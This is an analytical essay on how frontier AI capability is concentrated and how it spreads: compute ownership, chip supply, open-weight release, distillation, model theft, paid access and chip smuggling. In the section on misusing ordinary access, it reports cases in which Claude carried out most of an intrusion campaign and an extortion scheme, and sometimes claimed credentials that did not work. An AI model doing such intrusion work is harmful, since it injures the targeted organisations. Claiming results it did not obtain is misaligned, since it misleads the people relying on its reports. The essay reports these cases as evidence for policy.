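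Five American developers had the most computing capacity in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of that year, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI, as Musk's company is now called, 0.6 million. Some of these estimates are rough, and DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI used about half of its capacity for research and training and the rest to serve around a billion people.

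Ownership is just as concentrated. The world had about 20 million H100e in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few chips and rent nearly all the compute they use.

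The supply of new chips is even more concentrated. Scher's institute, MIRI, describes the supply chain in an essay on countries that refuse to join a halt. American companies, mostly Nvidia, design the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the processors in only a couple of plants, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies the processor with data.

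China is trying to reproduce every step of this chain. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce about 880,000 H100e in 2026, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Memory is the tightest constraint. Part of Huawei's 2026 output depends on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese memory. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese factories supplied, its output would still be about 11% of Nvidia's.

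Chinese developers also prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI. Consistent with this, DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia but to use them for running its models, not training them, TechNode (2026) reported. Those chips would amount to about 80,000 H100e by Epoch AI's performance figures.

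### Electricity and money

An H100 and its share of the server and other computing equipment draw about 1.45 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The 29,000 chips in the example would need about 42 megawatts, before cooling. OpenAI's fleet had a capacity of about 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025, enough to power roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the largest AI data centre by computing power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts it at 1.11 million H100e, with 946 megawatts for its computing equipment and a capital cost of $35.8 billion. A site in New Carlisle that Amazon built for Anthropic has overtaken it in electrical capacity, with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.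 The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so lists of the largest sites quickly go out of date.

China's greatest strength is electricity. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) concludes that China leads in energy, while the G7 countries and their partners dominate chips and cloud computing. Plentiful energy partly makes up for inefficient chips, as Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia illustrates. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips, a power capacity of 170 megawatts and a capital cost of $6.4 billion. That is about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power for 18% of the electricity and 18% of the cost, so Huawei needs about two and a half times as much electricity and money for each unit of computing. China can supply both,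 but it can't use the electricity for AI without chips. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that North America accounted for 80% of the power in 2025's proposals for giant data centres.

Many governments and companies could afford a single training run. The chips in the example would cost $725 million at about $25,000 each, Epoch AI's approximate price for an H100. Renting them for 100 days at $2 an hour each, roughly the going rate in late 2024, would cost about $140 million. Staying at the frontier costs far more. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, about $8 billion of it on computing. It has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, including what it needs to serve its users.

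Chinese companies have much less to spend from their own earnings. The six leading ones take in about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A government that saw AI as a matter of survival could ignore revenue. At its peak, the Apollo programme took 0.8% of American GDP, which would be about $244 billion a year now. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that if the US spent on that scale and put the country's AI chips under one organisation, it could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, using about 27 million H100e and 7.4 gigawatts.

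That is 400 times Grok 4's training compute. Berg and Ho assumed ample political support and no war over Taiwan, and they acknowledged that more money can't easily speed up test runs at intermediate sizes. Still, no other country could gather anything close to that many chips. If the United States ever broke a training ban it had signed, it would be by far the most capable violator.

### Researchers, algorithms and data

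Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people can do frontier AI research. That makes skilled staff scarce, and companies pay heavily for them. In 2025, Meta spent $15 billion on a deal to bring in the chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data. MIRI worries that if even a few leading researchers moved to a country outside an agreement, that country's projects would gain disproportionately.

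Few countries have people who have trained models at the largest scale. Poleg calculates from Epoch AI's database of notable models that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models (*Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*). The engineers who have run such projects presumably work mostly for companies from those two countries. Their experience matters because large runs go wrong in ways that small ones don't. OpenAI had more practice than almost anyone, but Berg and Ho mention that its GPT-4.5 took longer and needed much more human effort than the company had expected.

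Algorithms spread more easily than chips, through published papers, open-weight models and employees who change jobs. Goujon and colleagues rate China and the G7 group as equal in AI models, even though the G7 group dominates in chips. Chinese companies could hardly have achieved this unless their researchers and methods were about as good as the Americans'. A government starting from nothing could read the same papers, but it would have no team with experience applying them at scale.

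Data is probably the least concentrated input. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Much of that text came from the public web, which other developers can also collect. Developers who need more data pay specialists to write examples or have existing models generate them, so overcoming a shortage depends partly on having money and chips.

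### Ranking the actors

The table ranks six kinds of actor by computing capacity and shows how long each would need for the 10^26 FLOP run, again at 40% of top speed. The first three rows use estimates of real hardware, while the last three use assumed numbers of H100s to give a sense of scale.

| Actor | Computing capacity | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| US companies | 0.6 to 1.7 million H100e for each of the top five developers | Under 3 days at Colossus 2 |
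| Chinese companies | About 2.7 million H100e in total | 22 days at Alibaba's Zhangbei site, 36 days at Horinger |
| Other wealthy states | Large sites that mostly serve foreign companies | 12 days at the first stage of Stargate UAE, if the state took it over |
| Sanctioned states (Russia, Iran, North Korea) | Unknown; assume 10,000 H100s | About 290 days |
| Criminal and terrorist groups | Unknown; assume 1,000 H100s | About 8 years |
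| Individuals | Assume 16 H100s | About 500 years |

The Chinese total is the least certain of the real figures. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts it at about 2.7 million H100e by counting chips and 2.8 million by estimating how much computing China's AI services need. The chip count includes smuggled chips and rented Western cloud computing. Epoch AI leaves both out and finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Even ChinaTalk's higher estimate is slightly less than the computing power OpenAI and Anthropic together were using at that time.

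No single Chinese site has nearly as much computing capacity as the American ones. Epoch AI's list of large data centres includes Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, which has about 130,000 H100e, or 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Horinger is smaller but more informative about China's prospects under strict export controls, because it runs entirely on Huawei's chips. These chips probably perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest, so the table's figure of 36 days is optimistic.

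China's disadvantage in computing power matters much less for breaking a ban than for winning a race. The Scher draft sets a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP on training runs. A run of that size would take under nine hours at Horinger and about 37 minutes at Colossus 2. Either the US or Chinese government could break such a ceiling many times over with a small fraction of its country's chips.

Other wealthy countries host a lot of hardware but don't control all of it. The Emirati company G42 owns Stargate UAE, but OpenAI uses it. Epoch AI projects that the site will have about 250,000 H100e in December 2026 and 2 million by 2028. Epoch also lists a site in Malaysia with about 280,000 H100e, an Oracle site in Indonesia, and one in Portugal that serves Microsoft. A host government could seize the chips on its territory, but it would need engineers to run them and probably couldn't get replacements. MIRI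 points out that chips wear out and become obsolete, so a seized data centre would become less useful each year.

Epoch AI's list has no data centre in Russia, Iran or North Korea. This is good evidence that none of them has a site to rival the American ones, but weaker evidence that they couldn't manage a single large run, because the list mainly covers sites that will reach at least 100 megawatts (the threshold is lower outside the United States) and the example needs only 42. Russia could afford $725 million for chips, but it would have to get them through smugglers. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had supplied China with 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, so obtaining 29,000 is conceivable. The resulting model would still be trained with only a fifth of the compute used for Grok 4, and a site like Colossus 2 costs roughly as much as North Korea's economy produces in a year.

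Criminal and terrorist groups are much further behind. A rich criminal organisation could afford a thousand H100s, which would cost about $25 million and could perform 10^24 FLOP in a month. But it would also need people who know how to train a large model, and they can earn fortunes legally. An individual with 16 chips can modify existing models and do useful research, but cannot build anything near the frontier.

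### How long would a pause hold the others back?

Scher and colleagues put the catch-up time at about six months after an American pause and a couple of years after a joint pause with China. They cite only one earlier work for these figures and don't show how they arrived at either.

The estimate of a six-month American lead looks about right on the evidence from 2026, though slightly too high. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025. That gap is a reasonable stand-in for the one between the countries, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese and most of the leading closed ones are American.

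The measure covers only published models, and American developers may have better ones that they haven't released. Catching up is also easier than taking the lead. Chinese companies can learn from American models, partly by training on their outputs, but once they caught up they would lose that help and have to advance with their own ideas and far fewer chips than American companies have. If the United States paused alone, it would therefore lose its lead within months, but the Chinese companies that took over would probably progress more slowly than American ones do now.

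No comparable figure exists for the gap between China and whoever comes third. Poleg's finding that the rest of the world does almost no frontier training suggests that this gap is much wider than four months. But hardware alone would not maintain the gap, because the first stage of Stargate UAE could match Grok 4's training compute in about 58 days.

Developers who are behind also benefit as the compute needed for a given capability falls. If it kept falling threefold a year, after two years a developer could match Grok 4 with about 16,000 H100s running for 100 days. Meta used about as many H100s to train Llama 3 405B in 2024. A rich state that already has chips and can hire experienced engineers could therefore plausibly catch up in a couple of years. It would take longer to reach the current frontier, which has moved on since Grok 4, and longer still if the United States and China stopped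 their own research, because progress in algorithms would slow. Two years looks too short for a sanctioned state without a large stock of chips.

The estimate also depends on what the two countries do besides pausing. If they kept selling chips to everyone else, the third actor could keep advancing by buying them. If the two countries, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands all cut off supply, MIRI thinks an outsider would find it virtually impossible to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware.

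### What if someone finds a cheap method?

Ranking actors by computing power would be misleading if a new method made computing power much less important. DeepSeek-R1, a near-frontier model in its day, is the best evidence that this could happen. On the assumptions used above, training it would take only 1,200 H100s, worth about $29 million, running for 100 days. Almost any government and some criminal organisations could afford that.

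DeepSeek, however, had substantial resources, including an expert team, and the figures for its final training run exclude the experiments the team used to decide how to train the model. OpenAI was devoting about 900,000 H100e to research and development by the end of 2025, and much of the world's progress in algorithms has come from companies working at roughly that scale. A group with 16 chips can't test whether even a brilliant idea still works in a model ten thousand times larger.

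The gain in training efficiency they would need is also very large. In 100 days, a group with 1,000 H100s can do about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, so to match Grok 4 it would need a training method 145 times as efficient as Grok 4's. A group with 16 H100s would need one about 9,000 times as efficient. That is nearly five advances as big as the transformer's sevenfold gain, or a little over eight years of progress at the usual rate of threefold a year.

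Normally, a method that needs little compute would not put an actor with few chips in the lead, because developers with more chips could use it too. Under a ban, the leaders would have stopped, so that actor would only need to reach a fixed level, and it would benefit from every improvement that anyone published or leaked. MIRI concedes that research outside a coalition could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, though it expects this to take a compute-poor state many years. That seems right for steady progress, but nobody can rule out a sudden jump, and a restriction meant to last for decades would leave plenty of time for one.

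At the end of 2026, only American and Chinese companies, and any government able to take control of them, can build frontier models. A few wealthy states could perhaps join them within several years if they kept the chips on their territory and recruited the right people. Russia, Iran and North Korea might build a model well behind the frontier. For anything better, they would have to obtain a model that someone else had built, as criminals, terrorists and private individuals would.

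## How AI capability reaches actors who could not build it

An actor without the chips or engineers to train a frontier model can wait until training gets cheaper, download a published model, copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, steal a model's parameters, or pay for access like any other customer. Waiting can take years, while theft or paid access provides the newest model at once.

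### Cheaper training

Developers keep finding ways to achieve the same AI capability with less computation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. Each discovery can be made only once, so each further gain tends to take more research than the last.

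The threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues rely on comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, which found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Tadepalli pools four estimates, some for training models and one for running them, and gets a 2.5-fold yearly fall, with a range of about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold.

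These rates determine how long a fixed limit stays effective. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of k each year, it falls a hundredfold in log(100)/log(k) years. The table applies this calculation to the Scher draft's two thresholds and its limit of 16 H100s on private clusters.

| Yearly fall in compute | Years until 10^22 FLOP achieves what 10^24 does today | Years until one H100 achieves what 16 do today |
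|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11.4 | 6.8 |
| 2.5-fold | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 7.5-fold | 2.3 | 1.4 |

The parties could lower the limits to keep them equally strict in practice, but lower limits affect more people who pose no danger and eventually cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers and think it would be wrong to try.

The compute needed to match an individual model can fall much faster than the average. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Grok 4 scored 147 in July 2025. Less than seven months later, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 148 with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, roughly a ninetieth of Grok 4's. About 1,700 H100s could do that much arithmetic in 100 days. The comparison is rough, because the estimate of Grok 4's training compute is speculative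 and Moonshot may have learned from the outputs of American models. Even so, the first developer to reach a level of capability can use far more compute than a follower needs.

Small actors may also gain less than the average suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) points out that estimates like Ho and colleagues' measure progress over time, although the compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year over the same period. Some improvements, including the transformer, save a larger share of compute in bigger models. The paper concludes that small models have improved much more slowly than people had assumed. If so, someone with a small cluster will catch up more slowly than the table implies, and a ceiling on training compute would itself limit some of the gain from better algorithms.

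*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds that the rate varies a lot. It puts models on a common scale and measures how much they improved each year for the same training compute. The yearly gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units, depending on the compute budget. Threefold a year is a reasonable planning assumption, but negotiators shouldn't write it into a treaty as a fixed rate.

Progress could also speed up, because AI systems now do some of the research. Tadepalli models whether software progress could keep accelerating if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. That would require AI to take over research tasks quickly enough, and each doubling of cumulative research to at least double the amount of research a chip can do. The central estimate for the second condition is a 2.1-fold gain, which barely meets it. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, though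 Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability.

Using automated researchers to speed up AI development would most help a state that already has large data centres, since the automated researchers need chips to run. It is therefore a bigger problem for an agreement between great powers than for keeping AI from terrorists. A ceiling on the size of training runs would not prevent it, so the parties to an agreement would also have to verify limits on research.

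### Cheaper use

The price of using AI has fallen even faster than the cost of training it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for $0.0004 a question.

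Better algorithms and cheaper chips explain only part of the fall in prices. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. Combined with a threefold gain from algorithms, that would cut costs about 4.5-fold a year. Prices fall at a rate of 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold two years later, and Roodman and Bye suggest that one reason may be the premium developers charge for a new ability until competitors match it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower overall fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

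Lower prices let those who have access to a model do more with it, but they don't give access to anyone the developer refuses to sell to. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a job that costs a criminal group $1 million today would cost about $77,000 next year and $6,000 the year after. The real savings would probably be smaller, because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to such jobs, which also involve failed attempts and human supervision.

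### What happens when the leaders stop

Better algorithms make training cheaper, which has two effects, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every actor gets better performance for the same money, so the leaders should stay ahead.

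Suppose a leading company can train a model with 10^26 FLOP, a smaller company with 10^24 and a small group with 10^22, and efficiency improves threefold a year. The smaller company can match today's best model after 4.2 years and the small group after 8.4. But by the time the smaller company does so, the leader can achieve with 10^26 FLOP what would take 10^28 today, so the leader is still a hundred times ahead. In practice, frontier developers have pulled further ahead because they have also increased their training compute fivefold a year.

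The leading developers' advantage gives some protection, because dangerous capabilities are likely to appear first in the models of a few large developers, which have time to discover them and prepare before others catch up. Pilz and colleagues suggest, for example, that the best models could find software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. This works less well where attack is easier than defence. For example, even a much better biological model might not find a cure for a pathogen that a weaker one helped to design.

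A pause stops the performance effect for those who comply, but it doesn't stop the access effect. Pilz and colleagues describe something similar in fields where models run out of room to improve. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leaders gain almost nothing from further progress and everyone else catches up. In the example above, the leader's advantage over the smaller company would disappear after 4.2 years of a pause, and its advantage over the small group after 8.4 years. The leaders would still have more chips, so they could run more copies of their models for defence, but their models would be no better than those of the actors who had caught up.

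Pilz and colleagues conclude that a pause works best while few actors have the capability in question. A long pause would need global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and even these measures might not fully control the spread. This weakens the case for restrictions that last decades. In the earlier example, a steady 2% yearly chance of successful evasion gave a cumulative chance of 33% after 20 years. If the yearly chance started at 2% and grew by a quarter each year as training got cheaper, the cumulative chance would pass 33% in the eighth year.

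That calculation assumes research continues as before. A pause would probably slow the access effect too, especially if it also limited research. What already exists would still spread, including methods that companies had kept secret before the pause and that their employees remember.

### Published models

Downloading an open-weight model is much quicker than waiting for training to get cheaper. The user needs hardware to run the model but no expertise in building one. Even the strict Scher limit on private chips, sixteen H100s, would let a small group run most of the best open-weight models, because those chips together have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion parameters at one byte each.

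Epoch AI's general index puts open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones. But *How far behind are open models?* found a gap, across 17 benchmarks, of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer gap is probably more accurate for unfamiliar work.

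Hacking is the dangerous capability with the best measurements. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai published in June 2026, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 70 short tasks, it did as well as closed models from four months earlier, but it was almost seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

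It is unclear whether the gap is still closing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on Epoch's own index of hacking ability in October 2026. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, though it was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release. AISI saw some of the largest jumps it has measured in two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned that its estimate didn't predict how soon open-weight models would match them.

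Models that lag by six months can still enable serious harm. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. The models are also cheap to run. A long attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model got less far.

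Individuals with a home computer are further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers often tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer.

Once someone has published a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them. Anyone who downloads them can remove the model's safeguards and share copies, whereas the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and improve its safeguards. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper note in The Wire China that open-weight models cross borders through channels that governments often can't monitor. China blocks Hugging Face, the main Western site for sharing models, yet models from Chinese companies account for 41% of the site's downloads.

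A government that wants to close this route therefore has to act before publication. This is feasible in principle because few companies can train a model near the frontier, but neither of the leading AI powers seems eager to do it. Both see open-weight models as useful for their economies, and China also sees them as a way to weaken the effect of American chip controls. As of August 2026, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models didn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

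Loke and Casper think this could nevertheless be one of the easier subjects for the United States and China to agree on. Researchers in either country can download and test the other's published models, so checking them against a common standard requires no inspectors and little trust. The checks would come too late to recall a dangerous model, but they would show whether a government was letting its companies ignore the standard.

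As long as companies publish models this close to the frontier, restricting access to closed ones works for only months. Bessent's protocol to keep models from non-state actors would mostly give defenders time to prepare. A ceiling on training does more, because it prevents stronger models from existing, but it can't take back those already published. During a pause, the latest open-weight models would also stay closer to the frontier than they do now, because no better closed models would appear.

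### Copying a model from its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It appeals mainly to companies that can already train models and want to catch up, because a company still needs its own chips and engineers to do it. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek used distillation to build R1.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The same month, Google described a campaign that had sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts.

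Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of fewer than 700 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. This makes distillation hard to recognise from any single account and hard to prevent without restricting ordinary customers. Developers can look for patterns across accounts and ban those involved, or they can keep their best models from the public. Withholding a model stops rivals from distilling it, but the developer also gives up the revenue from selling it.

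If each exchange produced 10,000 tokens, the exchanges would total 160 billion tokens, about 1% of the text on which Meta trained Llama 3 405B. A company can use that much to teach its model to reason or write code more like Claude, but the model first has to learn from far more text. A criminal group without the chips for that initial training could only use distillation to improve a model that someone else had published.

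Distillation also stops helping once there is no better model to copy. During a pause, it would help an outsider approach the frozen frontier faster but do little to help them move past it.

### Stealing the parameters

A thief who copies a model's parameters gets the whole model at once. The files can run to terabytes, but anyone with unrestricted access could easily copy them. In 2024, RAND researchers led by Sella Nevo sorted possible attackers into five levels and proposed a matching level of security for each.

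| Level | Attackers | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists | One person, days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Major criminal gangs, insiders | 10 people, months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

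Whether only a state could steal a model depends on how well the developer protects it. If the developer's security stops only the first two levels of attacker, a criminal gang or a dishonest employee could succeed. If it also stops the third, the remaining threat comes from governments. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had designed its new security standard to stop criminal gangs, terrorists and most insiders, but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. A gang that wanted a frontier model would therefore do better to target a developer with weaker security, so any agreement to keep models from criminals would depend on the security of the worst-protected company.

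A model can leak without a break-in. In early 2023, Meta gave the parameters of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. This made a restricted model available to everyone, including people who could never have stolen it themselves. A state that stole a model would be more likely to keep it secret.

At the fifth level, the opponent attacks in several ways at once. It might recruit employees, tamper with hardware before delivery and study a building's electricity use and electromagnetic emissions, all in an operation lasting years. AI Frontiers compares the defences to those around the Manhattan Project: isolated buildings, armed guards and long background checks. Engineers who could work elsewhere might not accept such conditions. Nevo replied that only the small groups working directly with the full parameters would have to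 follow the strictest rules.

Nevo was less optimistic about models in use. He said there was no reliable way to connect a system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its parameters. A treaty that preserves the benefits of existing AI would keep those systems connected, so the risk would remain. But the treaty could reduce the number of places where the most capable models run, so defenders would have fewer to guard.

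Theft also makes computing power a less reliable guide to which actors have capable AI. North Korea has no known large AI data centre, but it has capable hackers, whom the FBI blamed for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. If it stole a trillion-parameter model and had 10,000 H100s, the number the last section assumed for a sanctioned state, it could run about 600 copies at 16 chips each, with every copy working on many tasks at once. It could not train a successor of the same size in any reasonable time, but it might not need one for cyberattacks.

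A stolen model now soon falls behind the frontier, so the thief has to steal again to keep up, but during a pause it would stay near the frontier indefinitely. A great power with engineers and data centres could also use it as the starting point for a secret project, which is much more dangerous than running it. One theft could save any state outside an agreement most of the two years that Scher and colleagues think it would need to catch up with the existing frontier.

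### Misusing ordinary access

The simplest way to use a frontier model is to become a customer. Access is immediate, and the user needs no chips. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of how a state group and a criminal misused Claude in 2025.

The state case came to light in September of that year. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that a group sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work.

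The criminal case was an extortion scheme that Anthropic described in August 2025. The operator used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and threatened to publish it. Some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic didn't say how much, if anything, the victims paid.

The criminal had at least as many victims as the state group. This is weak evidence of their relative skill, because a spy has to reach particular targets while an extortionist can choose whoever is easiest to attack. But it does show that access to the same model let a criminal operate on a similar scale to a government team. Neither case came close to catastrophe, but both involved models much weaker than those of late 2026. The cases are therefore better evidence about who tries to misuse AI than about how much damage such people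 could do now.

Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases. Access through an account is the only route on which the developer keeps control after the user gets access, so identity checks and monitoring can reduce the harm even if they miss some people. A government can require both without limiting training. But users who expect a ban can switch to an open-weight model that is several months older, and a state can fall back on its own human hackers. Limits on training would help against either group only by preventing the next, more capable model.

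### Training spread over many small sites

An actor that can't assemble a large data centre might instead train a model on many small clusters connected over the internet, but models trained this way are still far from the frontier. In late 2024, Prime Intellect used chips on three continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. In March 2026, independent contributors released Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that they had trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That run took nearly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute.

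Matching Grok 4 in 100 days would take about 9,000 clusters of 16 H100s, even if no time were lost to the slow connections between them. No criminal group could plausibly organise that many, and a government with 145,000 chips would have easier ways to use them.

However, this kind of training already matters for a strict ceiling. Covenant-72B used about half of the 10^24 FLOP that the Scher draft would allow and nearly 50 times the threshold for requiring approval. Eighteen clusters of 16 H100s, each small enough to stay outside a monitored facility, could together reach the ceiling in 100 days under the same ideal conditions. Their chips would cost about $9 million in total. The draft's limit on private clusters therefore works only if the authorities can also detect when owners of many small clusters are working together.

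## Evasion of chip export controls since 2022

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China, but smugglers have kept bringing them in. No other AI restriction has faced evasion on this scale. The export controls differ from a treaty because China never agreed to them. Reselling the restricted chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese police have no reason to look for them. The police would have at least some reason to look if China had signed a treaty limiting AI training.

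### How the controls changed

The first American measures covered chipmaking equipment and individual companies, such as Huawei in 2019. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes what followed. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of all advanced chips with certain characteristics, and a year later it tightened and widened the controls. Nvidia designed the H20 for China to comply with the rules, and Chinese buyers imported almost $18 billion worth, equivalent to about 220,000 H100 chips. In April 2025 the department required a licence for the H20 as well. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

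The United States both loosened and tightened its controls in 2026. It allows sales of the H200 to China case by case, although the chip is only one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). In May, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, confirmed that sellers also need a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) suggests that Chinese companies may have had 18 months to buy Blackwell chips through these subsidiaries without a licence, though Trump administration officials disputed whether the gap had ever existed. This dispute makes it hard for outsiders to say how much of the trade was evasion.

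### How many chips got through

Epoch AI is 90% confident that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips (H100e) into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. Epoch's figures imply that China had legally imported or produced roughly 1.2 million H100e, so smuggled chips would make up between about 20% and 57% of the country's total.

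Epoch AI reached this estimate in two ways. One, which it calls diversion, counts chips as they leave legitimate supply chains. From indictments and press investigations, Epoch compiled twelve cases involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for 89% of that computing power. Epoch lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100e, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

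The second adjustment depends on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch's median assumption is about 25%, based partly on research into detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects chip smugglers to be easier to detect than drug smugglers because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. It considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, though a footnote puts the top of the range at 60%. If 130,000 H100e from the known cases reached China, the total smuggled would be 520,000 H100e at a detection rate of 25%, 1.3 million at 10% and about 160,000 at 80%.

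The other method, resale, multiplies the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each one sells. In mid-2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers for 2024 and between 20 and 200 for 2025, most of them selling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It also assumed that 82% of smuggled chips pass through these sellers, with the rest going straight to their users. This gives a median of 700,000 H100e. The range is even wider, from 230,000 to 2.3 million, because neither the number of sellers nor their sales are well known.

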